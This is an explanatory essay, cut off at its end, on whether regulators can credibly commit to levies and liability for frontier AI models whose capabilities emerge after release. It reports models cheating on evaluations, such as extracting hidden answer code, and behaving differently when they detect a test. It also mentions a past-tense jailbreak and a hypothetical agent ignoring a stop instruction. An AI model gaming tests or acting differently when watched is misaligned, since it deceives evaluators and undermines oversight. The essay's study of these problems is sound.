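# Can regulators commit to rules and levies for frontier AI when capabilities are learned only after release?

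## Releasing a model before its capabilities are known

Frontier AI regulation covers the rules, charges and payments through which governments try to influence how companies build and release frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The developer is the company that builds a model and decides when to release it. Deployment means making the model available for use, whether to a few testers or to the public. The regulator is any agency, ministry or legislature that can charge, pay or restrict the developer.

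The regulator wants the developer to take care before release, but much of the evidence about how much care is worthwhile emerges only when people use the model. One option is for the regulator to promise in advance how it will charge, reward or restrict the developer once the results are known. The promise influences the developer only if the developer believes it, and the regulator may not want to keep it later.

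### Who bears the harm

A developer left to itself will probably take too little care, because other people bear much of the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a market failure, in which the developer's costs do not reflect all the harm its product does to society. In the report's example, someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the developer does not pay for the victim's psychological and social harm. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

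The developer also knows more than the regulator about what data went into the model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and it keeps much of this private. Outside testers depend on its cooperation. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR (2026) reports that it changed no conclusions because of this approval requirement, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information.

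### The order of events

Most of the argument about promises turns on who moves when. In its simplest form the sequence has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a policy.
2. The developer decides how much safety work to do, and spends money that it cannot get back.
3. The developer releases the model.
4. Use of the model reveals what it can do and how much harm it causes.
5. The regulator applies the policy it announced, or changes it.

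Whatever the parties decide or pay before step 4 is ex ante, and whatever they decide or collect after it is ex post.

Real releases follow these steps less neatly. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners, and it planned general availability in the following weeks. In this case the government stepped in between steps 2 and 3, and steps 3 and 4 overlapped because a limited release already yields some information. The sequence still captures the important point that the developer has to settle most of its safety work before anyone has seen the model in wide use.

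A regulator has good reasons to keep step 5 open. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards whenever significant information about a model's capabilities emerges after deployment. A regulator that follows the same logic will revise its policy in response to new information. But it may also be tempted to revise without any new information, because the developer has already spent its money. Economists call this temptation time inconsistency.

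### Why tests before release miss capabilities

If tests before release were accurate, the regulator could settle everything at step 3 and the problem would mostly disappear, but the tests have become less reliable as models have improved. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

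Testers usually measure a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, so the score depends on both. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three scaffolds across five models, makes this point about published scores in general and notes that METR's researchers treat their own figures as reasonable lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR from 2024 in which, on certain tasks, the method of drawing out a model's abilities made much more difference than the choice of model version. A released model can therefore become more capable without being changed, if somebody writes a better scaffold or finds a better way to prompt it.

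METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the uncertainty can be on the day of release. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

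| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. METR still used the long-run trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. The case is good evidence that one leading test failed, but weaker evidence that nobody could form a reasonable view before release.

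Use at scale reveals other behavior because no test team can try everything that millions of users will. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. In another study they describe, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Since the researchers found these errors by looking for them, a better test could presumably have found them too. Better evidence of what use reveals comes from a study in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

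After a model's release, skilled outsiders also discover what it can do. In October 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #190* that a group had used ChatGPT to build a full-chain exploit of the Chrome browser in six days and had claimed a $250,000 bounty. A full-chain exploit links several flaws into one attack. The case shows how a general finding that a model is good at hacking becomes specific knowledge of what it can break and how fast, though it does not prove that OpenAI's tests had missed the ability.

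#### Models that behave differently under test

Frontier models often detect that they are being tested, and some then behave differently. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that this ability grows with each generation, so a test environment realistic enough for one model may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, according to an OpenAI finding quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

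One would expect models to behave better when they detect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside tester peralice (2026) found something like this in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). Because such tests are expensive, peralice tried only this one change to the prompt, the most telling from an earlier round of tests. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

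OpenAI's own researchers found the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real use. The test measured whether a model working on a long task respected the warnings it came across. According to figures reported by Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

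Success seems to have depended on what the model inferred the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should heed warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt to check the cause. Telling a model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. Test cases and real cases were matched only approximately, and the sample was six models from one company, so the size of the gap may not carry over elsewhere.

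These testing errors are hard for a regulator to correct because they may make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and the developer's own figures may not show which. If tests always made models look safer than they are, the regulator could add a margin. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic reported test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

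Developers release models despite this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Levies, liability, subsidies and licences

A regulator has four main instruments for influencing the developer's choice at step 2, and they differ in what the regulator has to know.

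A levy is a payment that the developer owes to the state. An ex post levy falls due after the outcome, and its size may depend on the harm, the developer's revenue or something else the state can measure by then. Liability is a duty to compensate the people the model has harmed, who usually have to bring the claim themselves and show what caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that with AI, claimants can seldom trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build applications on the model, and the users.

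An ex ante subsidy is public money for the developer's safety work, paid before the outcome. The state can pay it without measuring any harm, but must distinguish real safety work from work that is only labelled as such. A licence is permission to develop or deploy a model, which the regulator can refuse, make conditional or withdraw. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences as one way to secure compliance with safety standards, and warn that they could stifle innovation. A licence requires the regulator to make a judgement at step 3, when it knows least, unless it keeps the power to reconsider later.

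Ex post levies take two forms. In one, the regulator fixes the formula at step 1, for example a charge equal to the harm found by an independent assessor. Nobody yet knows the amount, but the developer can work out what it would owe in each case and how much safety work would reduce the bill. In the other, the regulator keeps the power to choose the rate at step 5, after seeing the harm and the developer's profits. The developer must then predict both the model's behaviour and what the regulator will want by that time. Liability falls between the two, because the law states the principle in advance and a court decides the amount afterwards.

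A fixed formula settles a charge in advance only if the quantity it refers to is well defined. Suppose a regulator had promised to charge one unit for every hour of METR's time horizon. The charge for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been about 11 units or more than 270, depending on how the formula treated cheating. If the formula didn't specify this, someone would have to decide at step 5, and the rate would in effect be chosen afterwards.

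### A running example

Suppose a developer can do safety work that costs 10 units. The model has a 1/5 probability of being dangerous, and neither the developer nor the regulator can tell beforehand whether it is. If it is dangerous, it does 100 units of harm without the safety work and 20 with it. Otherwise, it does no harm. The developer releases the model with or without the safety work, the benefits are the same either way, and third parties bear all the harm.

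| | Without safety work | With safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the model is dangerous | 100 | 20 |
| Expected harm (one fifth of that) | 20 | 4 |
| Cost of the safety work | 0 | 10 |
| Expected total cost to society | 20 | 14 |
| Cost to the developer if there is no policy | 0 | 10 |

The work lowers expected harm by 16 and costs 10, so society gains 6 from it on average. The developer loses 10 and gains nothing, so it does not do the work.

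The assumption that the developer bears none of the harm is too strong, since a bad incident can drive away customers and damage its reputation. If the developer instead bore a share s of the harm, the work would save it 16s. That exceeds 10 only when s is above 5/8, so a developer that bore half the harm would still skip the work.

Whether the work is worth requiring also depends on the probability that the model is dangerous. The work prevents harm of 80 if it is, so it is worth doing whenever that probability exceeds 10/80, or 1/8. The true probability is 1/5, which is not far above that threshold, so a test that made the model look somewhat safer than it is could persuade an honest regulator not to require the work. The work also looks less worthwhile in hindsight than it was, because four times out of five the model turns out harmless and the 10 seems wasted.

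The developer will do the work only if policy makes it more than 10 better off, in expectation, than if it had not. A subsidy can do this before release. Under an ex post levy, the developer must decide at step 2 by forecasting what the regulator will do at step 5.

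## What time inconsistency means and how to recognise it

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the planner's best option when announced but no longer the best once other people have acted on it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Commitment is the ability to make a promise about future policy that others rightly expect the planner to keep. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government without commitment can do worse than one with it, even if both are well-meaning and fully informed.

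The result was surprising because discretion had seemed to allow any policy that a rule could require. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that, until 1977, an economist could answer any argument for a rule by saying that officials with discretion could adopt the same policy if it was good.

### The two-period argument

Kydland and Prescott suppose that everyone agrees on how to score outcomes. With two periods, the score is

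S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂)

where π₁ and π₂ are the government's policies in periods 1 and 2 (π is only a label), x₁ and x₂ are what private parties do in those periods, and S is the resulting welfare of society. Private parties behave according to

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people act in each period. X₁ depends on policy, and X₂ depends on policy and earlier behaviour. The argument depends on π₂ appearing in X₁, because people act in period 1 partly on what they expect the government to do in period 2. For a frontier model, x₁ is the developer's safety work, π₁ is any policy in force during that work, π₂ is the levy after release, and x₂ is whatever the developer does once the results are known.

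A government with commitment chooses π₂ in advance. At its best choice, a small change in π₂ brings no further gain:

∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The sign ∂ marks the effect of a small change in one quantity while the others stay fixed. So ∂S/∂π₂ is the later policy's direct effect on welfare, and ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ is its effect through behaviour in period 2. The rest of the left-hand side is its effect through behaviour in period 1, where ∂X₁/∂π₂ is how much the expected policy changes that behaviour and the bracket is how much such a change affects welfare, both directly and through its consequences for period 2.

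Now let the government choose π₂ again when period 2 arrives. Nothing it does can alter x₁ any more, so the whole product with the bracket drops out:

∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ = 0

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, the government chooses it taking past decisions as given and expecting to choose later policies in the same way. Consistency means only that the government will have no wish to depart from the policy, which may still be a poor one.

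The two conditions agree when either ∂X₁/∂π₂ or the bracket is zero. When ∂X₁/∂π₂ is zero, the expected policy has no influence on early behaviour. A Reserve Bank of Australia survey, *Time-Consistent Policy*, describes a related case, in which the problem does not arise because the government carries out its policy before private parties choose. When the bracket is zero, a small change in early behaviour is worth nothing to society. This would be roughly true of a developer that bore all the harm from its model, because it would already have taken care up to the point where a little more was worth just what it cost. Since people other than the developer bear much of the harm, a regulator of frontier AI can't count on either case.

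In the running example, suppose that the regulator promises an ex post levy equal to the harm. The levy itself costs society nothing, because it only moves money from the developer to the state, but suppose that collecting a levy of any size disrupts service to the developer's customers, at a cost of 10 units. A developer that believes the promise expects safety work costing 10 to save it 16 in levies, so it does the work. If the model then turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can no longer prevent the harm and collecting the levy would cost 10, so it would rather waive the levy.

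| What the developer expects | What the regulator does | Expected total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | Collects | 16 |
| Levy | Waives | 14 |
| Waiver | Waives | 20 |

The 16 is the earlier figure of 14 plus a one-fifth chance of the 10 units of disruption. The regulator would prefer the outcome at 14, but can reach it only by deceiving the developer. A developer that understands the regulator's position skips the work, and society ends up at 20. QuantEcon's *The Credibility Problem*, an online lecture, measures the loss from lacking commitment by comparing the outcome when the government moves before private expectations form with the outcome when it moves after. Here that loss is 4, the difference between 20 and 16.

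Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that kept revising a tax credit for investment. Each time, the government estimated how firms were behaving, chose the best credit assuming that behaviour would continue, and then found that it had changed. The process usually settled down, and whenever it did, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple fixed formula that did better, typically by a substantial amount. In one case the first two revisions helped, but the eventual result was decidedly worse than if the credit had been left unchanged. In another the process never settled, and the swings grew. These results come from a model economy and are a poor guide to the size of the effects elsewhere, but a regulator that re-estimated developers' behaviour after each release and adjusted its levy to suit would follow much the same procedure.

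### Flood plains, patents and savings

Kydland and Prescott give two examples without mathematics. In the first, society would be better off if nobody built houses in a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People would not live there if they knew the government would refuse to build flood defences. But they know it will build them, so they put up houses unless the law forbids it, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

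The other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it, and a government that considered only the present would cancel the patent. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would take this policy seriously. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the loss to consumers. The example is also a reason not to be too pessimistic about commitment, since governments mostly honour patents.

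The best-known formal case is the capital levy, a tax on wealth that people have already accumulated, which Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, analysed. A simplified relative of his model appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize. A government has to raise a fixed sum G from two taxes:

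θK(θ) + τL(τ) = G

Here θ is the tax rate on income from savings and τ is the rate on wages. K(θ) and L(τ) are the amounts of each kind of income, which shrink as the rates rise. People decide how much to save before the tax date and how much to work when it comes. A government that can commit to rates in advance sets the higher rate on whichever income shrinks less when taxed. A government that chooses on the tax date takes all the income from savings before it taxes wages, because the savings can no longer shrink. Savers foresee this and save nothing. Wages must then fund all of G, both tax rates are higher than under commitment, and everybody is worse off.

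The government confiscates all capital only if G is so large that it needs to tax wages in any case. In the version for students in UC Davis' *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, the government without commitment drops the tax on wages and sets the capital tax according to how much capital people have built up. The type of tax matters more than the size of G. *Time inconsistency of benevolent government* (Tesfatsion, 1986) reports Fischer's finding that the plan is consistent if the government uses only taxes that do not distort people's choices, such as a lump sum that a household owes however much it saves or works. With such a tax, the government has no distortion to avoid by changing its plan.

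Time inconsistency can arise without a greedy government or a divided public. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it appears even in a society of identical households.

### Forgiving charges and taking gains

The government ends up giving too much in the flood plain example and taking too much in the patent and savings examples. A regulator of frontier AI may be tempted to do either.

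The running example shows the generous error. The regulator threatens a levy to make the developer careful, but after the harm has happened, the regulator prefers to forgive the levy, particularly if many customers depend on the developer's services. Developers who expect this forgiveness take too little care.

A regulator makes the grasping error when it promises to leave a gain alone and later takes it. Suppose a developer can spend 30 on a safer design that will earn it 50, and the regulator promises no special tax. Once the design has been built and released, a tax of 25 would raise revenue without undoing the investment. But a developer that foresees the tax expects to keep only 25, less than the 30 it must spend, so it never builds the design. Economists call it hold-up when someone takes more from an investor after the investment can no longer be withdrawn. Kydland and Prescott saw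 the same danger in proposals of their time to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. They accepted that such a tax could not affect past decisions, but argued that companies would expect similar taxes in future and invest less in new supplies.

How a regulator is tempted to break its commitment depends largely on the developer's position when payment is due. It may want to excuse a struggling company that many customers depend on, or to impose a new tax on a rich one. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives examples of both temptations, in the regulation of banks that may be too big to fail and in the taxation of capital.

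The same developer could expect both forgiveness after a bad outcome and an extra tax after a good one. It would then gain less from avoiding the bad outcome, and so have less reason to take care. Because both errors weaken this incentive, they do not cancel out, even if the regulator collects the total revenue it planned.

### Four other reasons for breaking a promise

A regulator may depart from an announced policy for reasons other than time inconsistency, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose an agency announces in January a levy equal to the harm that an independent assessor attributes to a new model, with the proceeds going to the victims. A developer releases its model in March. In December the assessor reports 100 units of harm, and the agency waives the levy.

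The agency may have waived the levy because it learned something. Perhaps the assessor also found that thieves had stolen the model and removed its safeguards, and that no safety work available in January would have stopped them. The test is whether the agency would have written the exception into its January announcement if somebody had thought of it then. It probably would have written in an exception for theft of this kind, because charging for such harm does nothing to encourage care. The waiver then amounts to following a contingent rule, which is a rule written in advance that specifies what the regulator will do in each foreseen outcome. Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty in this way, by letting decisions depend on what the parties later observe. But if the agency learned only that the developer would find the levy painful, it probably would not have written in the exception,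 because exempting developers from painful levies would have removed most of the reason for announcing one.

Or an election may have brought in a minister who opposes all levies on AI. The test is whether the January officials would collect the levy if they were still in office in December and knew the December facts. If they would, the waiver comes from the change of government. Developers may distrust the levy just as much in this case, since, as Kydland and Prescott note, a change of administration affects expectations immediately. Broader political support for the levy would help here, but it would do little if the levy's own supporters were tempted to waive it.

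An agency may be unable to collect a levy because it has no lawyers to defend the levy in court or no legal power to see the developer's accounts. If it would collect once it had both, its problem is capacity. Money and Banking defines a lack of time consistency as a case where a later policymaker has both the means and the motive to break a commitment, whereas this agency lacks the means to keep one. The two problems can be hard to separate in practice, because an agency that would rather not collect has little reason to hire lawyers. Whether it asked for the money to hire them would be useful evidence.

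The hardest case to distinguish is an official whose own preferences change. The economist Robert Strotz studied such people in 1956. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the inconsistency in his work comes from preferences that change over time, while in Kydland and Prescott's it comes from the constraints the government faces. Suppose that in January the officials thought compensating the victims was worth the disruption to the developer's customers, but that in December, with the disruption imminent, they care more about avoiding it. The test is to hold the developer's safety work fixed and ask whether the officials, with their January preferences, would collect the levy in December. If they would, their preferences have changed. If they would waive it, they wanted the levy only for its effect on the developer, which is in the past by December.

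The waiver is therefore time-inconsistent if the harm was within the range everyone had allowed for, the same officials are still in charge and able to collect, and they would have made the same decision in January as they did in December if the safety work had already been finished.

### Can reputation keep the promise?

A regulator deals with the same developers repeatedly, and a broken promise today makes the next one harder to believe. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how much this can achieve. In their model a government chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, and surprise inflation brings some benefit, such as lower unemployment. Write i for actual inflation and e for the rate people expected. The cost in each period is

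(a/2)i² − b(i − e)

where a measures how harmful inflation is and b how valuable a surprise is. A government that takes expectations as given sets inflation at b/a. People see this coming, so there is no surprise, and the cost is b²/2a. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, the cost would be zero. If people expected zero and the government cheated, the cost would be −b²/2a, which is better still.

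Barro and Gordon then give the public a memory. After the government cheats, people expect the high rate for one period before they trust it again. Cheating gains b²/2a now and loses the same amount a period later, which is worth q times as much today, where q is a discount factor below 1. The loss is always smaller than the gain, so the ideal promise of zero inflation fails. A weaker promise survives, however. The lowest inflation rate that reputation can sustain is

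(b/a) · (1 − q)/(1 + q)

When q is 0.9, this is about 5% of the rate without commitment, and when q is 0.5, it is a third. So a patient government can get most of the benefit of commitment from its reputation alone.

Reputation can constrain a government even more if people punish cheating more severely. QuantEcon's *Credible Government Policies* solves a similar model with the harshest punishments that people could rationally carry out, and zero inflation becomes sustainable even for a government with a discount factor of 0.2. But the same model permits many other outcomes and doesn't determine which one occurs. The lecture quotes the economist Thomas Sargent as saying that the "multiplicity of credible plans replaces pessimism with agnosticism". With a discount factor of 0.95, equilibrium values run from −63.2 at worst to −15.1 at best, while a government that nobody ever trusts gets about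 −38.8.

The same calculation applies to the levy in the running example. Waiving it saves 10 units today. If developers then expect waivers, they skip the safety work, and society loses 4 on each later release (20 instead of 16). Suppose that q, the discount factor from one release to the next, is 0.9. If trust never returns, the loss is worth 36 today, so the regulator collects the levy. If trust returns after a single release, the loss is worth only 3.6, so the regulator waives it. The regulator has more reason to collect when other companies are watching. With five similar developers, the loss from one round of lost trust would be 18, which is more than the 10 saved by waiving.

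A regulator that expects few further releases under the levy has less to lose by waiving it. With a single developer and three releases to go, the loss of trust is worth at most 9.8, just short of the 10 that a waiver saves. Knowing which release will be the last makes the problem worse, and Barro and Gordon note that their mechanism cannot work with a known end. The regulator will waive the levy after the last release because no later promise depends on it. It therefore has no trust to protect at the release before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier release. A good record also takes time to build, because in the example only one release in five tests the promise.

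Even a regulator with a lasting reputation to protect may not collect a very large levy. If collecting one exceptional levy would close a major developer, a loss of 50 units, and waiving it would permanently destroy trust worth 36, the regulator would waive it. Similarly, Barro and Gordon predict high inflation during wars, when governments value revenue more and the future less. A history of collecting small levies is therefore weak evidence that a regulator will collect a very large one.

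Short terms of office lower q, the regulator's effective discount factor. In the example with one developer, even a permanent loss of trust deters the regulator from waiving only if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Suppose an official has a discount factor of 0.95 but also a 30% chance of leaving before the next release, and does not care what happens to a successor. Then q is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and the official waives. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules hard to change quickly, for instance by having new ones take effect only after two years, so that the promise would depend less on the patience of whoever was in office.

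## Charging developers for harm after release

A regulator that charges a developer for the harm its model causes only has to measure that harm afterwards, without knowing in advance what safety work the model needs. The developer, which knows the model better, then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than it is expected to save in charges.

In the running example, a developer that believes it will have to pay the levy spends the 10 on safety work, because the work cuts its expected levy by 16. The model has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, and the work would then prevent 80 units of harm. The levy also leads to the right choice when the numbers change. If the work cost 18, the developer would skip it, which would also be best for society because the work prevents only 16 units of expected harm. If another method also cost 10 but left 60 units of harm instead of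 20, it would cut the expected levy by only 8, so the developer would choose the first method. The regulator does not need to know these costs or effects, provided that the developer judges the danger correctly.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, prefers liability for much the same reason. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability's key advantage is that it directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, should mostly fill gaps until regulators have meaningful rules in place.

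Strict liability shares the levy's advantage, but a negligence rule does not. Under a negligence rule, claimants must prove that the developer took too little care, so the court has to work out what care the model needed. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law makes people pay for damage even if they took reasonable precautions. Strict liability comes close to a levy equal to the harm, except that the victims receive the money.

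### A levy the regulator would rather not collect

All this depends on the developer expecting to pay the full 100. The earlier version of the example assumed that collecting any levy disrupted the developer's service, but more plausibly only a large one does. Suppose the developer can pay up to 40 and stay open, but would have to sell its data centres to pay more, which would close a service worth 60 to its users.

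A levy charged after the harm only transfers money, so collecting 100 would bring society no gain and leave users 60 worse off. Collecting 40 would not make users worse off, so a regulator that cares about total welfare takes the 40 and forgives the rest.

| | If the developer expects the full levy | If it expects the regulator to stop at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on a dangerous model, without safety work | 100 | 40 |
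| Levy on a dangerous model, with safety work | 20 | 20 |
| Expected saving from the work | 16 | 4 |
| Cost of the work | 10 | 10 |
| Does the developer do the work? | Yes | No |

Society's expected cost is then 20 instead of 14. If the developer had believed the threat, it would have been careful, and the regulator would never have had to close the service, because a careful developer owes at most 20 and can pay that. The loss of 6 arises entirely because the developer correctly expects the regulator not to carry out the threat if it is careless.

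Changing the levy's formula does not make the work worthwhile for the developer. If the regulator charged careless developers 40 and careful ones nothing, the work would save a developer only 8 in expectation, still less than its cost. The regulator would also have to know who had been careful. With a levy equal to the harm, the developer does the work only if it could pay more than 70 and stay open.

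The regulator's reputation may help, though less than one might hope. Collecting the full levy closes the developer, so only other companies' trust matters. Suppose forgiving the levy destroys that trust permanently, causing a loss of 6 on each of their later releases, and the discount factor between releases is 0.9. With one other similar developer, the lost trust is worth 54, slightly less than the first developer's service, so the regulator forgives the levy. With two others, it is worth 108, so the regulator collects. The threat to collect is therefore weakest in an industry with very few developers.

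### Developers that cannot pay

The same expected saving of 4 can arise without any leniency. If the developer's assets are worth 40, even the strictest regulator can collect only 40. A company that loses everything once harm reaches 40 has no financial reason to care whether the harm is 40 or 100. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, from the title of a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

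In his essay for the magazine Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would exceed any plausible insurance policy and bankrupt the developer. Harm beyond that point would not affect the company's finances.

A regulator forgiving a charge and a developer being unable to pay it are problems that need different remedies. A stronger commitment to collect doesn't help when the developer has no money, but insurance or a larger reserve does. After an incident, investigators could distinguish the two by checking what the developer still owned when the regulator stopped collecting. If it still had valuable assets, the regulator chose to forgive the charge.

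Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, doubt that payments imposed after the outcome is known would be enough. They accept that, in principle, payments based on whether a technology proves harmful could align a developer's interests perfectly with the regulator's. But the regulator may learn of the harm only in the far future, when a charge has little influence on present decisions, and limited liability caps what the owners can lose. In their model, bounded payments after the outcome reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. They also cite past financial crises, in which limited liability led managers to take excessive risks.

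Some harms would be too large for any court or insurer to handle. If a disaster killed most of the population, there might be nobody to sue and no court to hear the claim. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophic scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, a levy equal to the harm leaves out most of what the regulator is worried about, even if the developer is wealthy and the regulator never waives the levy.

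### Weil's punitive damages for warning accidents

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would award them for a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, when that accident is linked to a risk too large to insure. A suitable case might be an AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop and loses a customer's savings, if the same fault in a more capable model could cause a catastrophe.

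How large should the award be? The developer should save as much in punitive damages by taking a precaution as society gains from the lower risk of catastrophe. A simple formula with this property is

P = e · pD / w

where P is the punitive award for each lesser accident, p is the probability of the catastrophe, D is the harm it would do, and w is the probability of the lesser accident. The last term, e, is an elasticity: the percentage fall in the risk of catastrophe that comes with a 1% fall in the risk of the lesser accident, when the developer uses the cheapest precautions against the latter.

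Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing 8,000 units and a 1 in 4 chance of a lesser accident costing 5. If both risks fall by the same proportion, e is 1 and the award is 32. Adding the 5 in compensation brings the total owed for the lesser accident to 37, which the developer in the running example could pay without closing. If halving the risk of the lesser accident cut the risk of catastrophe by only a quarter, e would be about 0.5 and the award 16.

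Weil uses the elasticity to answer an objection that readers raised when he summarised the proposal on the forum LessWrong. A developer facing large awards for warning accidents might remove the warnings without making the catastrophe less likely, for instance by patching the particular behaviour that gets it sued. Weil agrees that this is a potential problem, so he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the lesser harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. He wants the damages formula to put heavy weight on the elasticity. In the formula above, e is zero for an accident that the developer can cheaply prevent without affecting the larger risk, so the developer owes no punitive damages for it.

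This is a good answer in principle, but it would be hard for a court to apply. The judge would have to estimate how precautions the developer did not take would have changed the probability of an event that has never happened. The award is also proportional to p, on which informed people disagree. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile answers differed by a factor of about 100. An award of 32 could as easily have been 3.2 or 320. Charging after the outcome was originally attractive because nobody needed a forecast. Weil's proposal requires one again, though the court would make it later and with evidence from an actual accident.

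The developer may also again be unable to pay. If the lesser accident had a 1 in 20 chance instead of 1 in 4, the award would have to be 160. A notice for a talk by Weil at Harvard College (2026) describes a broader framework of strict liability, punitive damages, and compulsory liability insurance that scales with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The insurance would help by covering an award without the developer having to sell its data centres.

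Existing American law falls short of this in two main ways, according to Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Claimants must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages. Weil writes that most of his critics doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposal is politically viable, and that fewer dispute its merits if the risk is real.

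Whatever the formula, the proposal also helps a regulator worried about its own leniency, because it replaces one enormous bill that nobody would enforce with smaller ones that fall due while the developer is still solvent. A commenter on Weil's post feared that a company might face legal action for negligently killing one person but not for killing a million. If so, the regulator would have to rely on the smaller cases.

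### How expected rescues lead banks to take the same risks

Economists have studied official leniency most closely in banking, where governments have repeatedly rescued failing banks after promising not to. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) adds that the leniency one bank can expect depends on what the other banks do.

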